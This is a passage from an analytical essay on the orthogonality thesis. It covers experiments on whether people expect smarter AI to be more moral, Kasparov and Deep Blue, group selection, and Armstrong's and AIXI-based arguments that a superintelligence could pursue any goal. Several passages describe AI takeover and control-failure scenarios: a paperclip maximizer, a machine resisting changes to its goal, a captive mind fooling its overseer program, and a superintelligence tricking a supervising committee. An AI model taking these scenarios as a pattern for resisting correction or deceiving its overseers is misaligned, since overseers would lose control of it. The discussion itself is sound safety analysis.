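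The danger ratings were mixed. A more intelligent AI seemed clearly more dangerous in Pilots A, C and D, about equally dangerous in Studies 1a, 1b and 2a, and perhaps slightly less dangerous in Pilot B and Study 2b. In Study 3, participants expected the upgrade to make the AI both more trustworthy (by 18 points) and more dangerous (by 13). Myers and Everett suggest that intelligence makes an agent seem more capable of harm but less inclined to do it, and that these effects partly cancel out. This would explain the mixed results, but Myers and Everett proposed it after seeing the data.

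In Study 3, people seemed to distinguish knowing what is right from caring about it. Participants who expected a larger gain in motivation also expected a larger gain in trustworthiness. Among participants who expected the same gain in motivation, those who expected a larger gain in competence trusted the agent slightly less. Only a larger expected gain in motivation went with lower expected danger. These correlations don't establish causation, but they suggest that people would not be reassured by a machine that knew right from wrong but didn't care. If people are making a mistake, it is assuming that a more intelligent machine will care more about doing what is right.

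### Whether people are applying a rule about humans

If people had learned from other people that intelligent people are more moral, and then applied that rule to machines, they should apply it to Tom, the man, at least as strongly as to OmegaAI, the machine. In Studies 1a, 2a and 3, the effect of intelligence on morality or moral motivation did not differ reliably between the two. Contrary to this prediction, the effect was clearly larger for OmegaAI in Studies 1b and 2b.

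Myers and Everett suggest that people think morality comes naturally to humans and doesn't require much intelligence, whereas a machine would have to work it out by reasoning. The scores in Study 1a fit this explanation, as the unintelligent Tom scored 4.25 for morality and the unintelligent AI only 2.55.

Another possible explanation is that unease about the pill held down Tom's ratings in Studies 1b and 2b. Myers and Everett cite a 2022 study by Mika Koverola and colleagues in which people associated superhuman mental enhancement with immorality. Studies 1a and 2a, which had no pill, found no reliable difference between man and machine. But the pill is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Study 3 also used it and participants expected about the same moral improvement in both agents.

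A halo effect, in which one good quality makes people think better of everything else about someone, could also contribute. Myers and Everett argue that a simple halo would have raised all the ratings evenly, but competence rose more than motivation, and danger often rose as well. This counts against a halo as the complete explanation. Asking about an unrelated quality, such as a sense of humour, would have tested how much of the effect a halo explains.

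The results only partly support the calibration argument. People make the same kind of inference about humans and machines, but some of what they infer about machines seems to come from ideas about machines rather than experience of humans. For instance, they may assume that whoever makes an advanced AI will also make it behave well. Myers and Everett doubt this because their vignettes attributed the upgrade to a breakthrough in intelligence alone, but participants could still have made their own assumptions about the developers' intentions.

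People may not mean the same thing when they call a machine moral as when they call a person moral. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), participants rated 14 AIs and 12 other entities on mind and morality. They gave the AIs low to moderate ratings for agency (the capacity to think and act) and very low ratings for experience (the capacity to feel). Yet they rated the AIs higher on the corresponding moral qualities, which were responsibility for one's actions and being owed moral treatment. So someone who says that OmegaAI is "concerned with avoiding harm" may not mean anything like human concern. The ratings also varied between AIs, and the vignettes about OmegaAI gave little detail about what sort of system it was.

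### Intelligence and antisocial behaviour in humans

If people learned the rule from other humans, they may have learned something true. Most of the evidence concerns bad behaviour, which courts and clinics record more often than good behaviour.

Frisell, Pawitan and Långström (2012), in *Is the Association between General Cognitive Ability and Violent Crime Caused by Family-Level Confounders?*, compared the military test scores of 700,514 Swedish men with their criminal records. Among the brothers in the sample, men without a violent conviction averaged 5.2 on a nine-point scale of cognitive ability, compared with 3.8 for men with one. The gap is roughly 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations, depending on the group of brothers.

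Men with low scores may also come from harder homes, which could cause both the scores and the violence. Adjusting for family income, single motherhood and the size of the town hardly changed the result, but comparing full brothers shrank the coefficient from −0.19 to −0.10 per point of ability. For a man who would otherwise have a 5% chance of a violent conviction, scoring two points (one standard deviation) lower would correspond to a chance of about 10% with the first coefficient and about 7% with the second.

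Errors in the test would weaken the link found when comparing brothers, even if family background had no effect. Frisell and colleagues calculated that such errors would probably reduce the coefficient only to between −0.14 and −0.17, so something that brothers share must explain part of the association. The rest could still be due to something other than intelligence, such as impulsiveness. Ogilvie, Stewart and colleagues (2011) combined 126 studies of executive function, the mental abilities used for planning and self-control, and found that antisocial groups performed worse (d = 0.44).

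Clever offenders may also be better at avoiding conviction. Frisell and colleagues think this probably inflates their result, and *Psychopathy Scores Predict Recidivism in High-risk Youth* raises the same possibility about re-arrests. But the review chapter *Intelligence* reports that the link also appears in self-reported delinquency, and concludes that differences in detection do not seem to explain it.

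Other summaries find a weak negative association between intelligence and antisocial behaviour. Dolan (2026), in *People who engage in impulsive violence tend to have lower IQ scores*, describes a review of 131 studies by Ángel Romero-Martínez and colleagues. Across 33,118 participants, the correlations between intelligence and violent or aggressive behaviour ranged from −0.09 to −0.20. The strongest accounts for only 4% of the variation in that behaviour. *Untangling Intelligence, Psychopathy, Antisocial Personality Disorder, and Conduct Problems* (2019) reports that intelligence correlates at −0.13 with both antisocial personality disorder and conduct disorder, its counterpart in children.

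A small group may account for much of the association. *Evaluating and reformulating the developmental taxonomic theory of antisocial behaviour* cites early work in which delinquents scored an average of 8 IQ points below other young people. The gap was 17 points for those whose delinquency began in childhood and persisted, and 1 point for those who were delinquent only as teenagers. Knowing that someone is brilliant rather than average may therefore do little to help predict how they will behave.

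Evidence on motives gives even less support to the rule. *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad* combined 143 studies of psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism, three traits that involve disregard for other people. It found no meaningful relationship between intelligence and any of the three, apart from a small negative correlation with the impulsive, irresponsible side of psychopathy. People can lack these traits without being kind, so the studies do not measure moral motivation directly. But they suggest that clever people behave somewhat better than less clever people, even though they do not care much more about others.

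So participants had reasonable grounds for the mild inference they made about Tom's behaviour, but less reason to think that intelligence had made him care more. On a scale from −3 to 3, where 0 is the average person's morality, they rated the unintelligent Tom of Study 1a at −0.12 and the intelligent one at 0.60.

The human pattern may not extend to machines even as a rule about behaviour. Romero-Martínez and colleagues found that low intelligence is associated mainly with impulsive violence, and they suggest that people with fewer mental resources find it harder to handle frustration and talk their way out of conflicts. If that is why more intelligent people are less violent, greater intelligence would not have the same effect on a machine that never loses its temper. A machine that harmed people while counting sand would be following a plan, and greater intelligence would make that plan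 more effective.

### Whether the inference is a mistake

Myers and Everett call the belief that intelligence brings morality a "moral illusion", but their experiments cannot show that the belief is an illusion. OmegaAI does not exist, so there is no fact about its morality to check the ratings against. Even if every participant inferred morality from intelligence, the inference could be correct. Myers and Everett acknowledge that their findings stand whether or not the orthogonality thesis is true.

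They also cite research in which the outputs of more capable language models match human moral judgements more closely, and they attribute this mostly to deliberate safety training. If they are right, someone who expects a smarter chatbot to behave better will usually be correct about the ones companies sell, but would be wrong about an equally smart system without that training. That person might also see no need to pay for the training.

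It is unclear how far the findings apply today. *Experimental Studies on Perceptions of AI Intelligence and Morality, 2022-2025* (Everett, 2026) dates the data collection to 2023, when chatbots were new to most people and far less capable than they are now. Participants' familiarity with AI made little difference to their ratings, which is a weak reason to expect similar answers now. But people who have since spent years working with capable systems have evidence that nobody had in 2023, and it could have changed their expectations in either direction.

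All the participants lived in the UK and signed up through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, so people in other cultures may make the inference more or less strongly. The participants also judged a paragraph of text, and someone who watches a machine solve hard problems and then has to decide whether to rely on it may judge it differently. Such an experiment could also compare people's judgements with what the machine did next.

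## Two failed predictions: Kasparov on chess machines and biologists on group selection

OmegaAI is fictional, but people have made wrong predictions about real machines and animals. Yudkowsky uses two as warnings: a chess champion's opinion of chess computers, and a theory about why animals don't breed so much that their food runs out.

### Kasparov and the pawn

In 1989 an interviewer asked Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, whether a computer would ever hold the title. Two leading grandmasters had already lost games to computers. Kasparov called the idea ridiculous and, in the translation that Yudkowsky and Soares quote, added, "Never shall I be beaten by a machine!" He said that no program would surpass human intelligence, in which he included intuition and imagination. He thought it equally absurd that a machine could write a novel or conduct the interview, both of which language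 models now do.

Kasparov had some evidence for his view of chess. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, he recalls playing 32 chess computers in 1985 and winning every game. He got into trouble in one game and escaped by offering a sacrifice that the machine should have refused. That experience would have given anyone a low opinion of chess computers, but it was much weaker evidence about the computers of ten years later.

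On 10 February 1996, Kasparov lost the first game of his match against IBM's computer Deep Blue in Philadelphia. During the game, Deep Blue moved a pawn to a square where he could easily take it, but doing so would scatter his own pawns and somewhat expose his king. In *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence*, Kasparov called this "a wonderful and extremely human move" and said he might have played it himself. He had thought no computer would, because computers judged positions mainly by counting pieces and could not work out how a damaged pawn structure would matter later.

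Kasparov later found out that Deep Blue had calculated six moves ahead, to the point where it won the pawn back, so for Deep Blue the move was not a sacrifice. A human player would have given up the pawn because they judged that the position was worth it.

In the same game, Deep Blue used two moves to capture a stray pawn while its king was under fierce attack. According to the Washington Examiner, the experts were aghast, because no human would have dared to give Kasparov the extra time.

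### How a search finds an inspired move

A program like Deep Blue lists its legal moves, the opponent's replies to each, its own replies to those, and so on for as far as time allows. It then scores the positions at the end with a formula and works backwards, assuming that each side will choose what is best for itself. If $E(s)$ is the formula's score for a position $s$, and $s_m$ is the position after move $m$, the value of a position to the machine is

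$$V(s)=\begin{cases}E(s) & \text{at the limit of the search}\\ \max_m V(s_m) & \text{on the machine's turn}\\ \min_m V(s_m) & \text{on the opponent's turn}\end{cases}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a quiet move leads to a position worth 0.2 pawns to the machine, while giving up a pawn leads to a position worth −1 as soon as the opponent takes it. A program that stops searching there will play the quiet move. A program that searches further may find that it can always win the pawn back and reach a position worth 0.5, so it gives up the pawn. Both programs use the same scoring formula and neither has a concept of sacrifice, so they differ only in how far ahead they search.

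Deep Blue examined more than 100 million positions a second. Yudkowsky and Soares say that its scoring formula was fairly simple, but that its moves still reflected the long-term effects of a loose pawn structure because it searched far enough ahead to reach them. They are also confident that it had no love of chess and no wish to be the best, because engineers understood its code in detail. A promising young player who suddenly lost those motives would probably stop improving, but Deep Blue played well without them.

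Kasparov beat Deep Blue in their 1996 match. In May 1997 he lost to an improved version by 3.5 points to 2.5, the first match defeat of his career. Chabris points out in *Brave New Chess World* that Kasparov remained world champion because the title was not at stake. Yudkowsky and Soares get this wrong, but the error doesn't affect their argument.

### One assumption behind two errors

Yudkowsky and Soares blame Kasparov's prediction on mechanomorphism, the "mere machine" stereotype. They think mechanomorphism and its apparent opposite, anthropomorphism, both come from assuming that a mind can only work if it works like a human one. Someone who anthropomorphizes therefore concludes that a working mind must be humanlike, while someone who makes the mechanomorphic error concludes that a mind that isn't humanlike can't work.

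"If it works, it is humanlike" and "if it is not humanlike, it does not work" are logically equivalent, so one counterexample refutes both. Deep Blue is a counterexample for chess.

It is less clear that Kasparov made this assumption. Some of his remarks fit it well, such as "a machine will always remain a machine". But he could have reached the same prediction by remembering 32 easy wins and underestimating how fast computers would improve. He was also partly right that intuition matters in chess. Yudkowsky and Soares note that the best modern programs combine search with a neural network that evaluates positions without searching ahead, and that they play worse without the network. Kasparov's mistake was to think that nothing could replace intuition well enough to beat him.

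People may feel that a machine devoted to counting grains of sand must be stupid because they make the same assumption, that a machine can't really be intelligent if it cares about nothing that people care about. Deep Blue gives some reason to doubt this, since it played chess extremely well without any of the motives a human needs to become that good. But it could only play chess, and the dispute is about general intelligence.

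### Animals that limit their own breeding

In the early 1960s the zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards proposed that animals limit their own breeding so that their group does not outgrow what its environment can support (Tooby 2023, *On The False Allure of Group Selection*). He attributed this restraint to group selection, in which some groups survive or multiply more than others. Groups that bred without limit would exhaust their food and die out, leaving the territory to groups that restrained themselves.

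But restraint is easy to exploit. Sinervo explains in *Levels of Selection* (1997) that an animal that ignores the limit gets more resources and leaves more offspring, so its genes spread through the group. Animals also reproduce much faster than groups die out, so the unrestrained ones usually take over before group selection can have much effect.

In *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism*, on the Read the Sequences website, Yudkowsky gives the condition for restraint to spread:

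$$\frac{C}{B}<F_{ST}$$

Here C is the number of offspring an animal loses through restraint, B is the number its neighbours gain, and F_ST is how closely related the animal is, on average, to those neighbours. If restraint means that a fox raises one fewer cub and its neighbours raise two more between them, F_ST has to be above 0.5, the relatedness of full siblings, but most foxes that share a hunting ground are not siblings.

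He also reports a simulation in which restraint reduced an animal's fitness by 3%, while all-altruist groups did twice as well as all-selfish ones. Altruists and selfish animals both survived in groups of 25, but selfish animals took over completely when the group size doubled to 50 or the reduction in fitness rose to 6%.

Yudkowsky thinks the biologists went wrong because of how people look for solutions. In *Anthropomorphic Optimism*, he imagines a tribe that expects a food shortage. Someone might suggest that each couple have only one child, but nobody would suggest having as many children as possible and then eating the neighbours' children, because human brains don't produce ideas that people would find so repellent. Natural selection doesn't rule out solutions on that basis. On his account, the biologists thought of restraint because it appealed to them, and then looked for a mechanism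 that would produce it.

This is a guess about what they were thinking. Goodnight (2005), in *Multilevel selection*, says the theory was meant to explain why animal populations seemed to regulate their own size, so it was at least based on an observation. But the theory has few defenders. Goodnight, who studies group selection and thinks it important, still counts this use of it among the "dismal failures".

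### Wade's beetles

In *Group selections among laboratory populations of Tribolium* (1976), the biologist Michael Wade tested the effects of group selection on the flour beetle *Tribolium castaneum*. Every 37 days he selected among whole populations by the number of adults they contained. In one treatment the populations with the most adults founded the next generation, and in another those with the fewest did. In a control series he did not select between populations, so that he could see what selection among individuals did by itself.

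The selected populations diverged within three or four generations. *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor* reports that after nine rounds, the populations bred for large size averaged 178 adults and those bred for small size averaged 20. The controls had fallen from over 200 adults to about 50, which Wade attributed to selection among individuals.

Cannibalism was part of the explanation. Adult flour beetles eat eggs even under ordinary conditions, as *Priority determines Tribolium competitive outcome in a food-limited environment* notes, so selection could act on an existing habit. Wade found that cannibalism had changed, along with fecundity, body weight and development time.

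Yudkowsky describes only part of this, the populations bred for small population size, and says that the adults adapted to eat eggs and larvae, "especially female larvae". In his summary of the 1976 experiment, Wade does not mention the sex of the victims and lists cannibalism as one of several changes. Yudkowsky's main point still holds, because somebody who heard only that Wade was breeding for small populations would probably have predicted fewer eggs and not thought of adults eating the young.

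Wade instead concluded that group selection can act quickly and strongly. The populations bred for large size support this conclusion, because they stayed at 178 adults while the controls collapsed. If they stayed large partly by eating fewer of their young, then group selection did produce a kind of restraint, though not in breeding.

Wade's experiment also differed from the situation Wynne-Edwards had in mind. Wade picked populations for having few adults, whereas Wynne-Edwards's groups were supposed to survive by not running out of food. The beetle results show how selection for small numbers can work, but not what famine would have done to wild predators.

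Mathematical theorists had also made a mistake. Goodnight reports that every laboratory experiment on group selection had produced a response, usually far larger than the classical models suggested. Those models typically mixed the members of successful groups together before forming new groups, which erased the differences between groups in each generation. Wade instead kept beetles from the same population together. So a bad assumption in an equation can mislead people about evolution, as can their own preferences. Success in the laboratory also doesn't mean that group selection is common in nature. *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail* lists the conditions that favour it, such as small groups of close relatives with little migration, and reports that most biologists think these conditions are rare.

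Group selection can even produce outcomes a kind-hearted person would hope for. ProSocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection*, by the biologist David Sloan Wilson, describes William Muir's experiments on caged hens. When Muir bred from the best layer in each cage, the resulting hens attacked one another and egg production fell. When he bred from all the hens in the best cages, the resulting hens were peaceful and production rose by 160% in six generations. So we also can't reliably rule out an outcome of selection just because people would like it.

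A reader of Yudkowsky's essay objected that human societies short of resources have often enslaved their neighbours and stopped them having children. Yudkowsky replied that he had never said no human would think of such things, only that his readers and the group selectionists would not. He added that anthropomorphism is usually "1st-World-o-morphism". The lesson about the beetles is therefore partly about culture, not just the human brain.

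### Predictions that came true

Yudkowsky chose these examples because the predictions failed. If people had made only three predictions about animals or machines by thinking about what they wanted, two failures would be damning, but out of thousands they would mean very little. Nobody has a full list of such predictions, and the successes mostly go unrecorded because they are uninteresting.

Lara Foster, a reader commenting on the same essay, described a caterpillar crawling in a straight line across a field in Central Park. When she moved it, it set off in a new straight line. She worked out that the two lines met at a large tree about 15 feet away, so she carried the caterpillar to the far side of the tree. It turned around, crawled to the tree and climbed it. Foster doubted that the caterpillar had anything like determination and supposed that it was following a chemical from the tree.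 This is only one anecdote, but treating the caterpillar as if it had a destination gave her a correct and fairly precise prediction.

Kasparov also predicted Deep Blue successfully, later in the same match that had begun with his surprise. After losing the first game, he avoided positions that gave the computer a definite goal to calculate towards, such as winning material or attacking his king, because he thought it would drift without one. He also changed the order of moves in a familiar opening so that Deep Blue could not match the position to its database, and it failed to find a good plan. He wrote afterwards that his biggest advantage may have been that he "could figure out its priorities". He still lost to an improved version of the machine a year later.

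Foster worked out a goal from the caterpillar's path, and Kasparov used what he knew about how chess programs choose moves. Neither used empathic inference, at least in its simple form, which would have meant imagining themselves as a caterpillar or a computer. The failures came when people filled in the unknown part from human life, by assuming how a strong player must think or what a sensible group would do about a food shortage. This fits the earlier suggestion that people may be good at seeing that behaviour serves a goal and bad at guessing an unfamiliar goal, though a handful of cases can't establish it.

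### Abilities, solutions and final goals

Kasparov was wrong about what a machine could do, and the group selectionists were wrong about how natural selection would solve a problem. Neither prediction was about which final goals an intelligent mind could have, so neither failure directly tests the intuition that some goals don't fit some levels of intelligence.

The beetle case is most relevant to instrumental goals. If people know that a machine's final goal is to count sand and try to predict how it will do so, they may overlook methods they would find repellent, just as the biologists overlooked cannibalism. This is a reason to worry about what the machine would do, but it assumes that the machine could have that goal. Someone who thinks a superintelligence would abandon sand-counting can therefore accept everything Yudkowsky says about the beetles.

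Applying these cases to final goals requires an argument that the same habit of mind affects predictions about both methods and goals. That is plausible, since a person who can't think of a repellent method may also have trouble taking a pointless goal seriously. But the two kinds of prediction could also have separate causes, and a person who is bad at predicting methods might be good at predicting goals.

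Kasparov has since made a claim closer to the dispute. In an interview excerpted in *Kasparov on machine intelligence* (Friedel, 2026), he says that brute computing force now dominates AI, but that humans "still have a monopoly on evil" and machines only amplify what people do. A chess match could refute his 1989 prediction, but testing this claim would require finding out what a capable machine pursues when nobody has directed it to do harm. Even if he is right about evil, a machine would not need malice to cover Boracay in counting equipment and drive out everyone who lived there.

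## The paperclip maximizer: constructing a pairing that seems absurd

The paperclip maximizer has no malice either. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) imagined well-meaning programmers who mistakenly give a superintelligence the top goal of making paperclips. It turns the earth, and then more and more of space, into paperclip factories. According to *paperclip maximizer* (2022), paperclips suit the thought experiment because nobody is likely to build such a machine and because paperclips arouse little emotion, unlike curing cancer or winning wars.

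Bostrom wrote that a superintelligence with an arbitrary goal like maximizing paperclips "seems perfectly possible". To many people it seems absurd, and neither intuition settles the matter. Defenders of the orthogonality thesis have therefore tried to describe how someone could build such a machine, so that a sceptic has to say which step would fail.

### One planner with two goals

Economists and AI researchers often model a rational agent as one that maximizes expected utility. The agent gives each possible outcome a utility, which is a number for how much it wants that outcome. For each action, it multiplies the utility of every outcome by the outcome's probability and adds up the results. It then takes the action with the largest total:

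$$a^*=\arg\max_a\sum_o P(o\mid a)\,U(o)$$

Suppose a planner runs a steelworks and has to decide what to make from a year's supply of steel. Its forecasts, with invented numbers, are:

| Action | Outcome | Probability | Lives saved | Paperclips made (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make hospital beds | Hospitals buy them all | 0.9 | 200 | 1 |
| Make hospital beds | Most go unsold | 0.1 | 50 | 1 |
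| Make wire | The wire is good | 0.5 | 20 | 90 |
| Make wire | Much of it snaps | 0.5 | 0 | 30 |

If the planner's utility is the number of lives saved, beds score 0.9 × 200 + 0.1 × 50 = 185 and wire scores 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 0 = 10, so it makes beds. If its utility is instead the number of paperclips made, and nothing else changes, beds score 1 and wire scores 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 30 = 60, so it makes wire.

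The planner uses the same forecasts and method in both cases, so it plans as well for paperclips as for lives. It also doesn't need to value metallurgy for its own sake. If repairing the furnaces first would produce a tenth more steel, it would repair them first with either goal. Arbital makes a similar point against the objection that a paperclip maximizer would be a poor scientist because it lacks curiosity. Anyone who makes this objection is claiming to know a better way to make paperclips than the machine does, but a machine as clever as the critic would know it too.

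Arbital also gives the argument without a formula. If a rich alien offered a million dollars for every paperclip, people could work out how to make a lot of them without special difficulty. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake would have to answer the same factual questions. *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024) quotes Yudkowsky's last step, connecting the answers to whatever drives the machine's actions. People working for the alien would still want the money, though, and Arbital accepts that strong orthogonality would be false if an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake had to be somehow defective to miss that they are pointless.

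The steelworks example shows that the pairing is logically possible for a planner of this design. It doesn't explain how the planner gets its forecasts, and producing them would be most of a superintelligence's work.

### Armstrong's narrower thesis

Armstrong (2013), in *General Purpose Intelligence*, points out that the thesis is trivially true of machines with a replaceable utility function, but that neural networks and humans don't obviously have one. Armstrong wanted an argument that would cover such minds too. The argument moves from agents that are only logically possible to agents that are physically possible, given the laws and resources of our universe, and then to agents that people could build.

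He first concedes that the thesis is false if taken literally. Like Bostrom, he makes exceptions for goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and for goals so complex that they would cripple the agent, such as one that takes twenty years to check. The remaining claim is that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any other final goal. An agent can even have an impossible goal, such as disproving a basic rule of logic, because it can try and fail.

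Armstrong uses "intelligence" to mean instrumental intelligence, which he also calls efficiency. He counts an agent as having a goal if it brings about similar outcomes from very different starting positions, so a machine that ends up making ice cream wherever it starts has ice cream among its goals. These definitions are convenient for his argument, but Müller and Cannon, who think general intelligence includes judging one's own goals, could accept the whole argument and say that it isn't about general intelligence.

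The claim is also only that such agents can exist in some environment. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) offers counterexamples that depend on the agent's environment, but they count only against the stronger claim that a pairing of intelligence and goal can exist in every environment.

### AIXI, the ideal agent

For logical possibility, Armstrong relies on AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI doesn't know what sort of world it is in, so it considers every world that a computer program could simulate. Each world ν starts with a weight of 2 to the power −K(ν), where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. A world that takes 10 bits to describe therefore starts with eight times the weight of one that takes 13. AIXI reduces the weight of worlds that predict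 its observations badly, and chooses the policy π (a complete plan for how to respond to whatever it observes) with the highest expected reward:

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi}\sum_{\nu}2^{-K(\nu)}\,V_\nu^{\pi}$$

V is the policy's expected total reward in world ν. This is the steelworks rule with whole worlds in place of outcomes. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) explains that AIXI is optimal on average, meaning that no other agent has a higher expected reward across all these worlds with these weights, though another agent might do better in a particular world.

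Armstrong points out that AIXI works with any reward signal. If it is rewarded for paperclips, the same formula describes an ideal agent for making them. But this shows at most that such an agent is logically possible, because AIXI is incomputable, meaning no computer could run it, however large. Genewein and colleagues report that approximations exist but that the general ones are still impractical. AIXI's definition also places it outside the worlds it considers, so it can't represent itself as a machine that somebody might unplug. Genewein and colleagues cite recent work that extends the theory to agents inside their world.

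Another problem is that AIXI maximizes reward, not paperclips. In an earlier draft of the paper, *General purpose intelligence*, Armstrong wrote that AIXI would work for any utility function. A commenter replied that this was false, because AIXI can only maximize a signal that reaches its senses, and Armstrong thanked him for the correction. If the reward comes from a camera that counts paperclips, a doctored picture earns AIXI as much reward as a warehouse full of paperclips.

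Wyeth and Hutter (2025) have since removed part of this limitation in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. They replace the reward with a utility for each possible history of the agent's actions and observations, and prove that an optimal policy exists for any continuous utility function. Roughly, a function is continuous if events far enough in the future make almost no difference to the utility. Without this condition, there may be no best policy. For example, if an agent gets a utility of 1 − 1/t for first pressing a button at step t, it always does better by waiting one more step, but gets nothing if it waits forever. The result covers a wide range of strange goals, but the utility still depends on what the agent does and observes, so paperclips it never observes add nothing to the utility.

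The claim that AIXI is the most intelligent agent also depends on the weights. The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, so another language would give the worlds different weights. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) shows that AIXI can score close to the minimum on an intelligence measure that uses suitably chosen weights different from its own. This weakens AIXI's standing as an ideal, but the same objection would apply equally to an AIXI with the goal of saving lives.

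A more serious objection is that using AIXI as evidence is circular. Its definition specifies the reward separately, so the reward can vary while everything else stays the same. Heylighen thinks paperclip scenarios are highly unrealistic for this reason. What an evolved organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish, so its intelligence has values built into it. AIXI can't be used to answer this objection, because it has unlimited computing power and never has to select what is worth learning.

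Arbital replies that researchers have described agents that need less and less computing power, and that all these designs leave the choice of goal free. A sceptic would have to believe that further reductions are possible only for agents with certain goals. But in early 2017 the latest designs were still far from practical, because the computing time they needed grew roughly doubly exponentially with the size of the statements they considered.

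In the discussion below the article, the AI researcher Paul Christiano says that the only robust argument for the thesis concerns agents with unlimited computing power, and that it doesn't show whether agents with different goals can be equally efficient. He suspects that systems with more complex goals may have to do slightly more work. If so, human values are much more likely to make an agent less efficient than a goal of making paperclips is, which is the reverse of the misfit intuition.

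A small loss of efficiency might not matter much. Christiano imagines two projects competing to take over the world, with the more productive one certain to win. If productivity typically varies by a factor of two, a project with a 5% handicap still has about a 48% chance of winning.

### What a denier must accept

To get from AIXI to physical possibility, Armstrong imagines an agent with AIXI's impossible resources designing an ordinary machine to pursue its goal in our universe. If it could succeed, such a machine could exist, even though its imaginary designer could not. Anyone who denies the thesis must therefore think that for some goal G:

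1. No efficient algorithm with goal G can exist in the real world.
2. A being with goal G and unlimited time, intelligence and resources would fail to design one.
3. A human society that badly wanted to design one would fail, even with a million years and huge resources.
4. A rich human society that badly wanted to achieve G could not do so.
5. The same is true of every possible alien society.
6. No training by rewards could produce an efficient machine that pursues G.
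7. No evolutionary or environmental pressure could produce one.

Armstrong calls these extraordinarily strong claims. But he also says the others follow from the first, so they are not seven separate improbabilities. As a commenter on the draft objected, someone who thinks most goals contain a hidden inconsistency can accept the whole list without assuming anything more. The list is mainly useful for showing how much the first claim rules out.

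The fourth claim looks false for paperclips, since a rich society could make a great many of them. Armstrong suggests that a threat could motivate it to do so. But for people who made paperclips to avoid destruction, paperclips would be an instrumental goal and survival the final one. Their success would show that intelligence can serve a strange goal, but not that an intelligent agent can have one as its final goal. The list therefore makes it more plausible that such an agent is physically possible, but doesn't prove it.

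### Human motives and the gun

Armstrong argues that if people can build human-level AI at all, they could build one with any goal that even one human has ever had, most directly by copying that person's brain into a computer. Human motives vary widely, since humans have included saints, serial killers, conceptual artists, and people who ate parts of themselves or enjoyed watching public torture.

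This is decent evidence that developers could build machines with goals that most people find repellent. But the examples are all human, so they come from the same small cluster of minds that formed the intuition about which goals fit which levels of intelligence. A saint and a serial killer both get hungry and fear pain, and neither has a single final goal. A commenter on the draft said that some serial killers wish they didn't have the compulsion, so killing may not fully be their goal, but another replied that one genuine example is enough.

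To go beyond the cluster, Armstrong proposes changing a mind's goals. He imagines a charity worker obsessed with saving lives in distant countries, who never meets the people saved and doesn't want to. Someone replaces the goal of "saving lives" with "maximising the number of paperclips in the universe". This is the same swap as in the steelworks table, but the worker's mind has no labelled column of utilities to edit. Armstrong admits that this version is more speculative. The worker's planning might depend on pity, pride or an idea of what a death is like, and removing these could damage the planning too.

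Armstrong has another method, which needs no surgery. Someone who holds a gun to your head can make you do almost anything. Your final goal is to avoid being shot, your instrumental goals become whatever the gunman wants, and you are no less intelligent than before. People's instrumental goals, such as filling in forms, walking dogs and putting sharks into tanks, are also much more varied than their final ones. Armstrong would put the gunman and the victim into one machine. The "gunman" could be a simple program that measures progress towards a goal and punishes or erases the rest of the machine if there isn't enough. A salary could replace the gun. A humanlike victim might eventually want the goal for its own sake, as some hostages side with their captors.

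On Armstrong's definition, the whole machine has the gunman's goal, because it makes paperclips from many different starting positions. But the thinking part only wants to survive, and a clever captive looks for a way to take the gun or fool the gunman. The design therefore gives some reason to think that a human-level paperclip-maker could be built, provided that the simple program can measure paperclips reliably, but it is much less convincing for a superintelligence. Armstrong similarly says that another of his designs, in which a committee of human-level AIs supervises a superintelligence, fails if the superintelligence can trick any committee.

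### Whether every superintelligence would end up with the same goals

Armstrong thinks the thesis is most vulnerable for superintelligent machines, because the process that produces them might not be able to reach every goal. He calls it "incompleteness" if large categories of goals are out of reach, and "convergence" if every superintelligence people design ends up with one of a small set of goals. Someone who expects a paperclip maximizer to discover true morality and adopt it is predicting convergence.

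Goals would have to converge even if the designers knew about it and did everything they could to prevent it. The machine would usually resist the change too, since switching from paperclips to thumbtacks would mean fewer paperclips. Armstrong also asks why failed attempts to instil a goal should lead to the same few goals every time. Accidents and faulty programming seem more likely to produce a wide range of goals. A critic could answer that reflection, unlike an accident, might lead every sufficiently intelligent mind to the same goals.

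His most interesting argument concerns an Oracle, a superintelligence that only answers questions about the world. If people could build one, they could connect it to a human-level AI whose goal was to make paperclips. That AI could ask the Oracle what would result from each action, then choose the one that led to the most paperclips. Together they would be a superintelligent paperclip-maker. In the steelworks table, the Oracle would fill in the forecasts and the human-level AI would choose which column to maximize.

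A human-level AI might not think of the best actions to ask about, but it could ask the Oracle for a plan. The argument then depends on whether a machine could answer such questions without having goals of its own that made it refuse. Armstrong finds it hard to believe that only agents with certain goals could have a general ability to predict consequences. If he is right, anyone who can build an Oracle could also build a superintelligent paperclip maximizer, though nobody has shown that people can build an Oracle.

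Armstrong says that the paper does not prove the thesis for machines people could build. He defends a weaker claim for those machines, that high intelligence constrains final goals very little. His case is also weaker against incompleteness, because there could be some goals that no superintelligence can have, even if superintelligences don't all end up alike.

None of this makes a paperclip maximizer likely. *A Tale of 2.5 Orthogonality Theses* objects that even if everything Armstrong expects someone who denies the orthogonality thesis to believe is false, the motives of superintelligences could still be strongly correlated, as human motives are. Armstrong's draft had a section on probability, which predicted that the thesis would have "pretty much collapsed" by the eve of the first AIs, because people would know enough about the methods and the designers to expect particular goals. Until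 then, he thought, people should treat the question as open. A commenter complained that this seemed to make all goals equally likely, and the published paper leaves the section out.

### Imagining and constructing

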